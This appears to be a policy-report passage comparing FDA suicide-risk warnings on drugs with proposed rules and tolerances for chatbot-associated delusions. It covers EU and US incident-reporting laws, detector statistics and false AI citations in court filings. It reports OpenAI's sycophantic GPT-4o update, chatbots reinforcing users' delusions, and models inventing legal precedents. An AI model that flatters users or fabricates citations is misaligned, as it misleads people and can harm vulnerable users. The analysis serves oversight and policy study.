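*Smoking Cessation and Hospitalized Patients* cites a much larger estimate of 17,000 avoidable deaths a year nationwide, which is hard to believe. Desai and colleagues' figures imply about 1.1 deaths for every 1,000 patients who missed out on varenicline. At that rate, 17,000 deaths would require about 15 million such patients every year, but only 8.9 million Americans received the drug in its first five years.

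At the end of 2018, after the warning had been removed, the number of veterans taking varenicline was still 42% below its peak. *Utilization of varenicline among Kansas Medicaid enrollees* found that use in that state grew no faster after the removal. Medicaid prescriptions nationwide did pass their old peak, but the programme also covered many more people by then.

### Montelukast

When the FDA required a boxed warning for montelukast, a drug for asthma and hay fever, it had much better evidence than it had for varenicline in 2009, and the best of that evidence was reassuring. The FDA (2020) had used insurance records to match 457,377 people with asthma who started montelukast with the same number who started inhaled steroids. The rate of self-harm with montelukast was 0.92 times the rate with steroids, with a margin of error from 0.69 to 1.21.

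The evidence against montelukast included 82 reports of suicide over 21 years. Of these, 48 contained too little information to assess, and many of the remaining 34 mentioned other risk factors. The drug also reaches the brain in rats, which makes a psychiatric effect more plausible but doesn't show that one occurs.

The FDA strengthened the warning on montelukast largely because people with hay fever had many safe alternatives and because doctors and families often did not know about the existing warnings. *Montelukast deprescribing in outpatient specialty clinics* adds that patients had complained that doctors never discussed the risks with them. The agency advised hay fever patients to take montelukast only if other medicines had failed or caused problems. It asked doctors to weigh the risks and benefits for asthma patients.

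There was also good reason to doubt the reassuring study, because insurance records don't show a child who has nightmares and gets better when her parents stop the tablets. Jaffe, Berliner and colleagues later searched doctors' notes as well as coded records and found 20% more patients with psychiatric or sleep problems (*Use of Clinical Notes to Assess Neuropsychiatric Events After Montelukast Initiation*, 2026).

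Most of the montelukast use in the insurance study also came after the FDA's first alerts in 2008, so patients may have known to stop at the first sign of side effects. An early warning can make a drug look safer in later studies. Anthenelli and colleagues describe a similar problem with varenicline, where doctors may have given sicker patients other treatments.

Later evidence on montelukast is mixed. *Meta-analysis of the relationship between montelukast use and neuropsychiatric events* combined 11 trials with 4,402 patients and found no significant increase, while The Medical Letter cites a study with an odds ratio of 1.91. *Comparative analysis of adverse drug reaction reports for leukotriene receptor antagonists* gives a reporting odds ratio of 19 for suicidal thoughts, but its margin of error, from about 10 to 39, implies that the comparison drugs had only about eight such reports.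 Years of publicity had also encouraged people to report this reaction to montelukast by then.

The warning affected asthma patients too, although the FDA's firmest advice was about hay fever. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026) found that the rate at which asthma patients started the drug fell by nearly 30%. Overall use fell by only about 5% in two years, so most people who already took it probably continued. The pandemic began in the same month as the warning, but use of other non-inhaled asthma drugs kept rising.

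### Antidepressants for young people

The FDA had its strongest evidence when it required a boxed warning on antidepressants for under-18s in October 2004. It had pooled 24 placebo-controlled trials, in which about 4% of young people on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* gives the relative risk as 1.95, with a confidence interval of 1.28 to 2.98. Because the trials were randomised, the illness was unlikely to explain the difference. In 2007 the agency extended the warning to people under 25.

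The trials could not show what would happen if fewer young people took antidepressants. According to Desai and colleagues, prescriptions for children and adolescents fell from 4.1 million in 2002–03 to 2.8 million in 2006–07. *Too Many Avoidable Suicides Occur Worldwide in Young Patients* attributes an increase in completed suicides to the warning. *The FDA “Black Box” Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* describes two patients whose refusal to take antidepressants may have put them at greater risk, but case reports like these have the same weakness as the reports about varenicline.

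Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, examined the research on the alleged harms of the suicidality warning on antidepressants and concluded that the warning was justified. Much of the dispute concerns studies that compare trends in prescriptions and suicide across whole populations. Such studies can't show whether the young people who died were the ones who had gone without treatment, and other changes in the same years could explain the results.

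The evidence that antidepressants increase suicidal thoughts in some young people is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the warning increased suicides. Both claims could still be true, since a drug might cause suicidal thoughts in some patients in the first weeks and protect others over several years. The FDA issued the warning to the whole country at once, which left no comparison group that could show whether it increased suicides.

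### GLP-1 drugs for weight loss

GLP-1 drugs imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite. Three of them, Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound, carried a warning about suicidal thoughts from the day the FDA approved them for weight loss. The agency based the warning on reports about older weight-loss medicines. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* notes that psychiatric reactions were a major concern with weight-loss drugs that act on the mind. GLP-1 drugs approved for diabetes had no such warning.

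The FDA began investigating GLP-1 drugs in July 2023 after reports of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in people taking them. Reuters had found 265 such reports since 2010, according to KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*. The agency's first review found no link in the trials, but each trial had too few cases to rule one out.

The FDA (2026) then pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials, covering 107,910 patients, and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, depression or psychosis. It also studied 2.2 million people with type 2 diabetes, comparing those who had started a GLP-1 drug with those who had started another type of diabetes drug, and found no increase in self-harm. In January 2026 it asked the manufacturers to remove the warning. Its announcement gives no margins of error, so readers can't tell how small an increase the studies could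 have missed. The investigation took two and a half years, much less than the seven for varenicline, because the FDA could use existing trials.

### What moved the regulator

| Drug | Evidence behind the warning | FDA's decision | Time since its first public alert | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants for under-18s | 24 pooled trials | Boxed warning, 2004 | 1 year | Extended to under-25s; effect on suicides disputed |
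| Varenicline | Case reports | Boxed warning and compulsory trial, 2009 | 19 months | Trial ruled out a large increase; boxed warning removed in 2016 |
| Montelukast | Case reports and animal studies, despite a reassuring study of records | Boxed warning and advice to try other hay fever drugs first, 2020 | 12 years | Evidence still mixed |
| GLP-1 weight-loss drugs | Reports about older drugs | Ordinary warning at approval | No earlier alert | No increase found; removal requested in 2026 |

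The strength of the evidence does not explain these decisions well, since the FDA required the same kind of warning based on 24 trials in one case and on case reports in another. All four cases involved possible suicides, so severity explains why the FDA acted early but not why its decisions differed.

*Alternatives* mattered most for montelukast. The FDA had the same doubts about the drug for asthma and hay fever, but it was stricter about hay fever, which many other medicines treat well. *The size of the benefit* made the agency more lenient about varenicline. Smoking kills so many people that the FDA never advised any group against the drug, even when it believed the risk was real.

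*Reversibility* made warnings attractive because the FDA can change a label without taking a medicine away from anyone. But the figures for varenicline suggest that a warning can reduce a drug's use as a restriction would, and that this effect may continue after the warning is removed. In the threshold formula, the harm from a warning has to include people giving up a useful treatment because of it.

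The FDA also required less evidence to add a warning than to remove one. This is reasonable when a missed harm is much worse than a needless warning. It was harder to defend for varenicline, because smokers who avoided the drug faced a well-established risk of dying from tobacco. The compulsory trial was the best part of the varenicline decision, because without it the argument over the warning might never have ended.

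### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

All four kinds of drug had gone through placebo-controlled trials before approval, so the FDA knew roughly how much good they did and could sometimes reuse the trials to look for harm. No developer had to run comparable trials before releasing a general-purpose chatbot. A regulator who wanted to repeat the GLP-1 review for chatbots would have almost no trials to combine and no reliable estimate of the benefits a restriction might take away.

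Even a trial as large as EAGLES would be too small to measure first episodes of psychosis. But EAGLES included nearly 400 people with psychotic disorders, all of them stable when they joined. Researchers could recruit similar patients, randomly assign each to either a more agreeable chatbot or a less agreeable one, and measure changes in existing delusions. They would have to stop quickly if anyone got worse.

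Trials of a chatbot would need to finish before the developer replaced it. The FDA waited seven years for the results of the EAGLES trial, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed.

Studies of health records would also be harder for chatbots than for drugs. Insurers record who received montelukast and when, and researchers could compare those patients with people who took another asthma treatment. Medical records rarely mention chatbot use, and it is unclear what chatbot use should be compared with. Someone without a chatbot might talk to a friend, search the internet or lie awake alone, and each alternative would give a different estimate of the harm.

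The most important difference between the drug cases and chatbots is legal power. The FDA could order Pfizer to change varenicline's label, give patients a written guide and pay for a trial, because Pfizer needed the agency's approval to sell the drug. No health regulator has comparable power over general-purpose chatbots. Chatbots also have no standard label to change and no prescriber to discuss it with the user. A warning would have to appear in the chatbot itself, where people might ignore it, and we can't estimate from the drug cases how many would.

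A developer could test a less agreeable version of its chatbot on a random half of its users much faster than Pfizer tested varenicline. The FDA made Pfizer run its trial, EAGLES, but nobody can make a chatbot developer run such a test, and a developer that ran one voluntarily could withhold an unfavourable result.

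## Writing triggers into laws and company procedures

Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have begun to give regulators a little of the power over AI developers that the FDA has over drug companies. Their laws specify in advance what a developer must report and how quickly. Most of the drafters had sudden disasters in mind, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model, and their definitions of what must be reported rarely cover a delusion that grows over months of conversation.

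| Rule | In force | Time limit | Would a chatbot-associated delusion count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | August 2026, but with little to apply to before December 2027 | 15 days, or 10 for a death | Hardly ever |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its code of practice | August 2025 | 15 days, or 10 for a death | Possibly, if it is serious and the developer thinks a link is likely |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | No |
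| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Yearly reports from July 2027 | Only if the user also expresses suicidal thoughts |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | No |

### The European rules

The AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several harms, including a death or serious harm to a person's health. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a condition that requires a hospital stay as serious harm to health, and a "serious psychological disease" that interferes with daily life. A psychosis that puts someone in hospital therefore counts as serious harm to health.

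Causation is the harder condition. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, *Article 73*, a company has to report an incident once it has established a causal link or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. If someone has died, a suspected link is enough. The guidance treats an incident as the cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. How this applies to delusions depends on what counts as the harm. If the harm is the psychosis, and chatbots raise the risk only slightly, a link is unlikely in any one case. If the harm is the particular delusion, such as a belief that a conscious chatbot needs rescuing, it could hardly have taken that form without a chatbot. The guidance gives examples about misread scans, loans and job applications, but none about mental illness.

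Article 73 covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or form part of a regulated product. A general-purpose chatbot does not become high-risk just because people confide in it. A chatbot sold as a medical device could be high-risk, but under Article 73 its maker would have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, since medical device law has its own rules on injuries.

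The dates are confusing too. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and Article 73 is not among the parts with a later one, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so Article 73 seems to have nothing to apply to until then. The Commission was supposed to issue its guidance by August 2025. It opened a consultation on the draft that September, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). When it proposed changes to the Act, it still listed the guidance as in preparation.

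Article 55 matters more for chatbots. It requires companies to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office if their general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. This duty began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce it began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The European Commission notes that the code's safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies.

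Companies that sign the code agree to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users a way to report them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that they must update the authorities every four weeks until the incident is resolved and send a final report within 60 days after that. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the 15-day limit applies to serious harm to mental or physical health.

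Of the five rules, only this one might realistically require a developer to report a chatbot-associated delusion. But the developer first judges whether a link is likely, and outsiders may never learn what it decided. Mengesha and colleagues point out that no one has to combine the EU's incident reports or publish them. The timetable is also designed for incidents with a clear end, such as a data breach, and it is hard to say when a company has resolved an increased rate of delusions.

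### The American rules

SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Harm to users counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the kinds of conduct listed in the law, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. If chatbot flattery caused 10,000 psychotic episodes a year, they would not qualify, because they would not come from a single incident and the law does not list flattery. New York's RAISE Act has a shorter reporting deadline, but Mengesha and colleagues describe its scope as similarly narrow.

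SB 243 covers companion chatbots, defined broadly enough that a general-purpose chatbot might qualify. Operators must publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services, and must remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027 they must also report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. An adult who believes he is a prophet but has no thoughts of suicide triggers none of these requirements. The yearly count will also be hard to interpret, since an operator that refers people readily will report more referrals than one that ignores them.

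The FDA's rules depend on what a company says its product is for. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *AI-Enabled Psychotherapy Chatbots* (2026) explains that a chatbot offered as psychotherapy is a medical device, whereas a "wellness" or "companion" chatbot is not. The FDA had approved no psychotherapy chatbot by early February 2026. A company can avoid the FDA's scrutiny by not claiming to treat anyone, even if users talk to its chatbot about the same things they would discuss with a psychotherapy chatbot.

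State attorneys general have made the demands that come closest to covering delusions. In a December 2025 letter, they asked 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, to commit by mid-January to safeguards such as testing models for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release and letting outside auditors publish their findings without the company's approval. They also asked companies to handle these outputs much as they handle security breaches, by publishing timelines for detecting and responding to them and directly notifying users who had been exposed. The letter created no new legal duty, but the attorneys general warned that such outputs might already violate state law.

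In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the company behind Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The order did not require them to change their products, and it was not specifically about delusions.

### A test of reporting rules on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested whether rules of this kind would detect the harms they are meant to detect. They wrote eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response, based on AI laws and on practice in public health, finance, cybersecurity and other fields:

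1. AI was a causal factor.
2. No law excludes the incident, for example because it is military.
3. It is one of a few events that always need a response, such as a model helping someone to make a chemical weapon.
4. It shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case assessors treat them all as one.
5. The harm is of a recognised kind and is severe.
6. Containing it requires several countries to cooperate.
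7. It does permanent damage in one country that affects others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a wider weakness.

They then applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available. Five incidents qualified for an international response, two qualified for an alert, and three qualified for neither. The criteria worked well for a state-sponsored cyberattack, which had a recognisable start and an identifiable role for AI. In one of the three incidents that qualified for neither, a school shooting, the AI was a possible means of detection, not a cause. OpenAI had allegedly flagged the attacker's violent conversations but not told the police.

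Psychological harm from chatbots was among the five only because of the fourth criterion. No single conversation was severe enough, and nobody could tell whether the harm in any one case would have happened without AI. The assessors therefore grouped the conversations and judged their combined severity.

That result is less secure than it looks. The fifth criterion requires severity of at least 4 out of 5, yet Gomez and colleagues report that psychological harm scored only 3 in each category of their scale. The scale has no rule for combining scores from several categories, so the decision to escalate depended more on the assessors' judgement than on the written criteria. The assessors also relied on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, which is not a count of people ChatGPT has harmed. The test shows that a rule can be written to include diffuse harms, but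 not that this harm is severe.

Gomez and colleagues use the ten incidents to identify four faults in the design of existing laws. Some laws require *confirmed harm* even when the developer can see only the danger. A developer may see its model explain how to make a nerve agent without learning what the user did next. By contrast, governments must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak.

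Laws also tend to assess each incident alone. Financial firms in the EU must add together computer failures that share a root cause, but SB 53 has no such provision.

Other thresholds are hard to test in practice. A developer cannot easily tell from its data when harm to someone's health has become "serious". SB 53's figures are clear, but so high that a breach could psychologically harm 10,000 people and still fall below them. The EU's rules for financial firms are more practical because they set moderate limits on several measures, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses.

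The last fault is the most relevant to delusions. Existing rules are written for *separate events*, but some harms are *standing conditions*, which continue at a low level across a large population with no distinct start or end. Under a rule for separate events, a standing condition either triggers a permanent emergency, which soon makes the alarm meaningless, or never triggers a response at all.

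### Tolerances

Gomez and colleagues propose setting a *tolerance*, a rate of harm fixed in advance, and requiring someone to respond if harm exceeds it. Banks already do something similar with fraud. Because they cannot prevent it entirely, they compare their losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set level. The Bank of England also requires financial firms to decide how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

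Banks could make such comparisons across the industry only after agreeing on what to count. The international banking rules known as Basel II gave them common categories for losses from fraud, system failures and other operational problems. Chatbot developers have no equivalent, so Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on categories of harm first, then replacing occasional research reports with continuous monitoring, and only then setting tolerances. If developers set tolerances first, each will in effect choose its own baseline.

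The comparison with fraud is limited because a bank can usually establish that a particular payment was fraudulent and how much money it lost, whereas a developer sees only text that suggests someone may be ill. A tolerance based on change would also miss a chatbot that has worsened delusions at the same rate since its release, because that rate becomes the baseline. It would be better to combine a limit on increases with a separate investigation of whether the existing rate is acceptable. If twice as many people use the product, the number harmed can also double while the rate stays within its tolerance.

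### When the detector changes

Suppose 0.07% of a chatbot's one million users, or 700 people, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given month. The developer's software has a *sensitivity* of 90%, so it flags 630 of them. Its *specificity* is 99.9%, so it wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, or about 999 people. Most of the roughly 1,629 people it flags are therefore false alarms.

The total can change for reasons that have nothing to do with anyone's health:

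| | Users with real signs | Specificity | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 700 | 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 1,629 |
| Real signs double | 1,400 | 99.9% | 1,260 | 999 | 2,259 |
| Detector becomes slightly less specific | 700 | 99.8% | 630 | 1,999 | 2,629 |
| Real signs double and detector improves | 1,400 | 99.95% | 1,260 | 499 | 1,759 |

Losing a tenth of a percentage point of specificity raises the total by 61%, more than doubling the number of people with real signs would. In the last row, that number has doubled, but the total has risen by only 8% because the new detector makes fewer mistakes. A regulator who saw only the totals would probably worry more about the month when specificity fell than about a month when the number of people with real signs doubled.

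The developer can largely solve this by having clinicians read a random sample of the flagged conversations. If they read 400 in the first month, they should find about 155 with real signs. They could then estimate that 630 of the 1,629 were correctly flagged, give or take about 70. At half an hour per conversation, the reading would take 200 hours, which any large developer could afford.

Reading flagged conversations does not reveal the cases that the detector missed. Only 70 of the more than 998,000 unflagged users are missed cases, or about one in 14,000, so a random sample of a thousand would probably contain none. If the developer improved the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 99%, the number of correctly flagged users would rise from 630 to 693 even though nobody's health had changed. The developer should therefore run the old and new detectors on the same conversations for at least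 a month and adjust the baseline for the difference.

### An alert, a review and an end date

If the true figure stays at a baseline of 630 correctly flagged users per million, the clinicians' monthly estimate will usually vary by chance between about 550 and 710. An alert at 800 would therefore produce very few false alarms, and it would catch a doubling of the true figure at once. But if the true figure rose by a quarter, to 788, the estimate would stay below 800 in more than half the months. A second alert, triggered whenever the three-month average exceeds 720, could catch such a rise.

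An alert should start a timetable known in advance. In the first three days, staff could check whether the detector, the model or the mix of users had changed. If none of these explained the rise, the developer would tell the regulator within 15 days and take a step that is easy to make and reverse, such as going back to the previous version of the model. A full review would follow within 90 days, and the measure would then lapse unless someone gave written reasons for keeping it. Safety measures can last for years, as the FDA's boxed warning on varenicline did for more than seven. An end date makes it harder to leave a measure in place merely because nobody has reconsidered it.

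A developer cannot tell from the rate of harm alone when to lift a measure. If the rate has fallen back to 630, the danger may have passed, or the measure may be all that is keeping the rate down. The developer could find out by lifting the measure for a randomly chosen tenth of users. On a chatbot with 100 million users, that would be 10 million people, and the detector would normally flag about 16,300 of them in a month. If lifting the measure raised the number of people with real signs by 10%, the detector would flag about 630 more, far more than chance would explain. The same software scans both groups, so its errors largely cancel out. The rule could be to lift the measure for everyone if the trial showed no meaningful rise, and otherwise to renew it for another 90 days.

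A tolerance tells the regulator only when to look. Before imposing anything drastic, she would still have to judge causation.

### How OpenAI withdrew a flattering update

OpenAI made a decision of this kind in April 2025, though no tolerance or legal duty required it to. It described the decision on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. On 24 and 25 April, it had released an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

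The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

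The numbers deserved less weight than they got, because both the training and the trial relied on users' approval. A model that has learned to please users will do well in a trial of whether users are pleased. The testers' unease was the only evidence that did not depend on that approval. Since the existing version worked, a delay of two weeks would have harmed hardly anyone, so even a modest probability that the testers were right would have justified waiting.

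By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from users' complaints and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Nobody had shown that the update had made anyone ill. OpenAI acted because the model was clearly not behaving as intended and because the update was easy to reverse.

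None of the five laws would have required OpenAI to report the episode, even if they had all been in force. The update was not a catastrophe, and OpenAI knew of no hospital admission caused by it. One rule in Article 73 would be useful in such cases. It requires a company to inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. A developer could comply by sending a short notice and keeping a copy of the faulty model, and could still restore the old version within the hour.

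Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the trial results looked good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let some users try updates early and comment on them. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. These changes were sensible, but they are voluntary, and OpenAI can weaken them without anyone's approval.

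The reversal also restored a version of GPT-4o that nobody had shown to be safe. The faulty update was in use for less than a week, so it can explain few of the reported harms that began that spring and summer. Many of the best-documented delusions developed in conversations with other versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI had compared the update with the previous version and then returned to that version. A rule that limited only how much a new version could change from the last one would have led to the same decision.

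GPT-4o itself was much harder to remove than the update. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a companion, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI finally withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given the size of ChatGPT's user base, that could still mean several hundred thousand people. Withdrawing a model soon after its release avoids much of this problem, because few people have become attached to it yet.

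### Does mandatory reporting reward not looking?

OpenAI knew the update was sycophantic because it was monitoring its chatbot, and it voluntarily published its estimate of users in crisis. Journalists, lawyers and researchers have quoted the figure since, while companies that published nothing have attracted less attention. A law that requires companies to report what they find could add to the disadvantage for companies that look for harm. Article 73's time limits run from the day the company "becomes aware" of an incident, so a company that never examines its users' conversations may never have anything to report.

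Suppose two chatbots each have 700 users per million with real signs of psychosis or mania. One developer's software detects 90% of them and the other's detects 30%. The first developer would report 630 and the second 210, so the company with weaker detection would appear three times as safe. Finding a case also creates a responsibility to act on it, as OpenAI found when people asked why it had not warned the police about the school shooter.

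Experience in other industries suggests that the objection is serious. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, note that compliance can be low even where reporting is compulsory, as with vaccine reactions. They expect reporting to work best when companies also want to solve the problem, or when the law protects those who report. In American aviation, for example, pilots and others can report safety problems confidentially, and regulators offer them limited immunity from penalties.

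Legal protection for chatbot developers who report incidents would have to be narrow. A law could prevent a plaintiff from using the report itself as proof of fault while still letting her obtain the conversations and test results behind it. The European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm act legal doubts that this will hold in practice. Full immunity would go too far, because a company could then report a dangerous fault and keep selling the product without legal risk.

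Bommasani and colleagues also suggest excusing developers from some reporting if they test a product sufficiently before release and publish a summary. This seems unwise for diffuse harms, because the sycophantic update passed its tests before release and users found the fault within days. Their advice to start with a narrow list of reportable harms is more useful, since a regulator with a small staff could soon have more reports than it can read. They cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyberattacks will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years.

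Voluntary reporting has the same fault in a worse form, because a company can avoid looking for hazards and also conceal any it finds. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers can see most AI hazards before anyone else can, yet have the least reason to report them.

A better law would require developers to measure harms as well as report them. Every large developer would publish the same figures each quarter, even if it believed nothing had gone wrong: how many people used each version and for how long, how many the detector flagged, and how many of a random sample the clinicians confirmed. An outside auditor would run the same test conversations through every company's detector, so the public would know whether each one found 90% of the real cases or 30%. A company that stopped looking would get a poor score instead of a clean record. Fines should be heavier for failing to measure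 than for reporting a high rate, because regulators can do very little without a rate to investigate.

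## False citations in court filings

False citations are much easier to confirm than delusions, but nobody knows how common they are. People who rely on the same count disagree about how serious the problem is.

### What Charlotin's database includes

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began his database of hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025 to find out whether they were really an issue in the courts. He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts the details. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

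Charlotin includes a decision in his database if the court discusses AI use in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that a party relied on AI-invented material. Most entries concern invented precedents, but some concern false quotations from real cases, or real cases that do not support the argument. An allegation of AI use is not normally enough, but he includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed it, which he calls a judgement call. The database misses fakes that no judge noticed or wrote about. An entry does not have to involve a punishment. Of 28 entries from mid-January 2026 about people representing themselves, 16 record a warning and only two record a fine.

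This case definition combines whether a citation is false with whether AI produced it, but the two questions are better kept apart. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious precedents in a brief. The lawyer admitted that they did not exist but denied using generative AI to write that section, and the court did not determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that another tracker nevertheless listed generative AI as the system responsible. A British list that reached 100 entries in October has the same problem. Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that the list mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases.

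Judges still have good reason to suspect AI when they find an invented case. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, describe such citations as exceedingly rare before generative AI. The software they tested did find more than ten mistyped citations in appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, but those were errors in citing real cases, such as a wrong volume number.

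The database has a column for the AI tool, which often reads "Implied" because the court or Charlotin inferred the use of AI from the errors. Other entries read "Unidentified", for instance when a party concedes that AI was probably responsible but no one names the program. In October 2026, Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which 321 were "Implied", 145 were "Unidentified", and 117 named a tool. About 57 of the 117 named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT's large share may simply reflect how many lawyers use it.

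Even when a lawyer names the tool behind false citations, the lawyer may be wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Attorney Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Citations in Filing* describes a lawyer who first blamed a research tool in Westlaw, a large legal database. He later realised that ChatGPT had altered his citations when he pasted in his draft to improve the writing.

### Why the count grew

By Vaquill's count, American decisions involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, with another 361 by 10 October 2026. There were 885 entries for people representing themselves. If these were spread over the years in the same way, about 310 would date from 2025 and 545 from 2026. Three counts of the downloadable file, including one in eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026), show how steady the split between the two groups has been:

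| Date of the count | Lawyers | Self-represented people | Self-represented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (Pfefferkorn) | 114 | 160 | 58% |
| March 2026 (eDiscovery Today) | 257 | 412 | 62% |
| October 2026 (Vaquill) | 587 | 885 | 60% |

The count of lawyers' cases, like a count of drug reports, depends on how much people use the tools and check their output, as well as on how reliable the tools are. Its fifteenfold rise from 2024 to 2025 therefore does not mean that the tools became fifteen times as unreliable. Charlotin also started looking only in 2025, so he had to find the earlier cases after the fact.

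AI use has clearly grown. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that the share of federal civil cases brought by people without a lawyer (*pro se* litigants) rose from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% afterwards. Citation checking has grown too. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that compare citations with court records. Currier quotes an *ABA Journal* report that more courts now criticise "non-offending counsel", which gives lawyers a reason to check their opponents' citations.

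The number of cases appeared to fall in 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. According to Robert, he attributes the decline mostly to better AI models. But some decisions take months to reach him. By the quarterly figures, 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026 and roughly 1,700 from before June, yet the database held only 1,522 at the end of May. If about 170 recent cases are similarly missing now, they could account for the whole drop of 59 between the second and third quarters, and for much of the apparent drop since. The rapid growth of 2025 has probably stopped, but it is too early to be sure of a decline.

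Cases from state courts are especially easy to miss. In June 2026 Charlotin's database had about 720 federal and 340 state cases, according to UNC Law Library. The legal research service Lexis had attached warnings to 673 federal and 216 state decisions, and its competitor Westlaw had attached them to 645 federal and 152 state decisions. The three federal counts are similar, so an estimated rate for federal courts would be more reliable.

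### How many filings contain a false citation?

UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) counts 367 known incidents in federal courts in 2025. The Decoder's *AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* reports that self-represented people brought 41,490 civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, or 16.8% of the total, which implies about 247,000 civil cases overall. The rate is about 1.5 known incidents per 1,000 new civil cases. The first quarter of 2026 had more than 225 incidents, a pace of about 3.6 per 1,000. Both rates are approximate because the years don't match exactly and some incidents arose in appeals or criminal cases.

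If 60% of the 367 incidents involved self-represented people, as in the whole database, their rate was about 5.3 per 1,000 cases, compared with about 0.7 for everyone else. Self-represented people are less able to check a citation, but judges may scrutinise their filings differently, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

A rate per document is harder to estimate. If each case contains three documents that cite precedents, there would be 741,000 such documents, and known incidents would affect one in 2,000. But the risk of using AI depends on how many of those documents AI helped to write and how many fake citations the courts missed.

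Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that Stanford University researchers found signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit) they examined from Santa Clara County, California. However, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Applying that range to the federal documents gives between 74,000 and 726,000 written with AI. If courts caught between half and one in twenty of the documents with false citations, there were between 734 and 7,340 such documents. The share of AI-assisted documents with a false citation could then be from one in 1,000 to one in ten.

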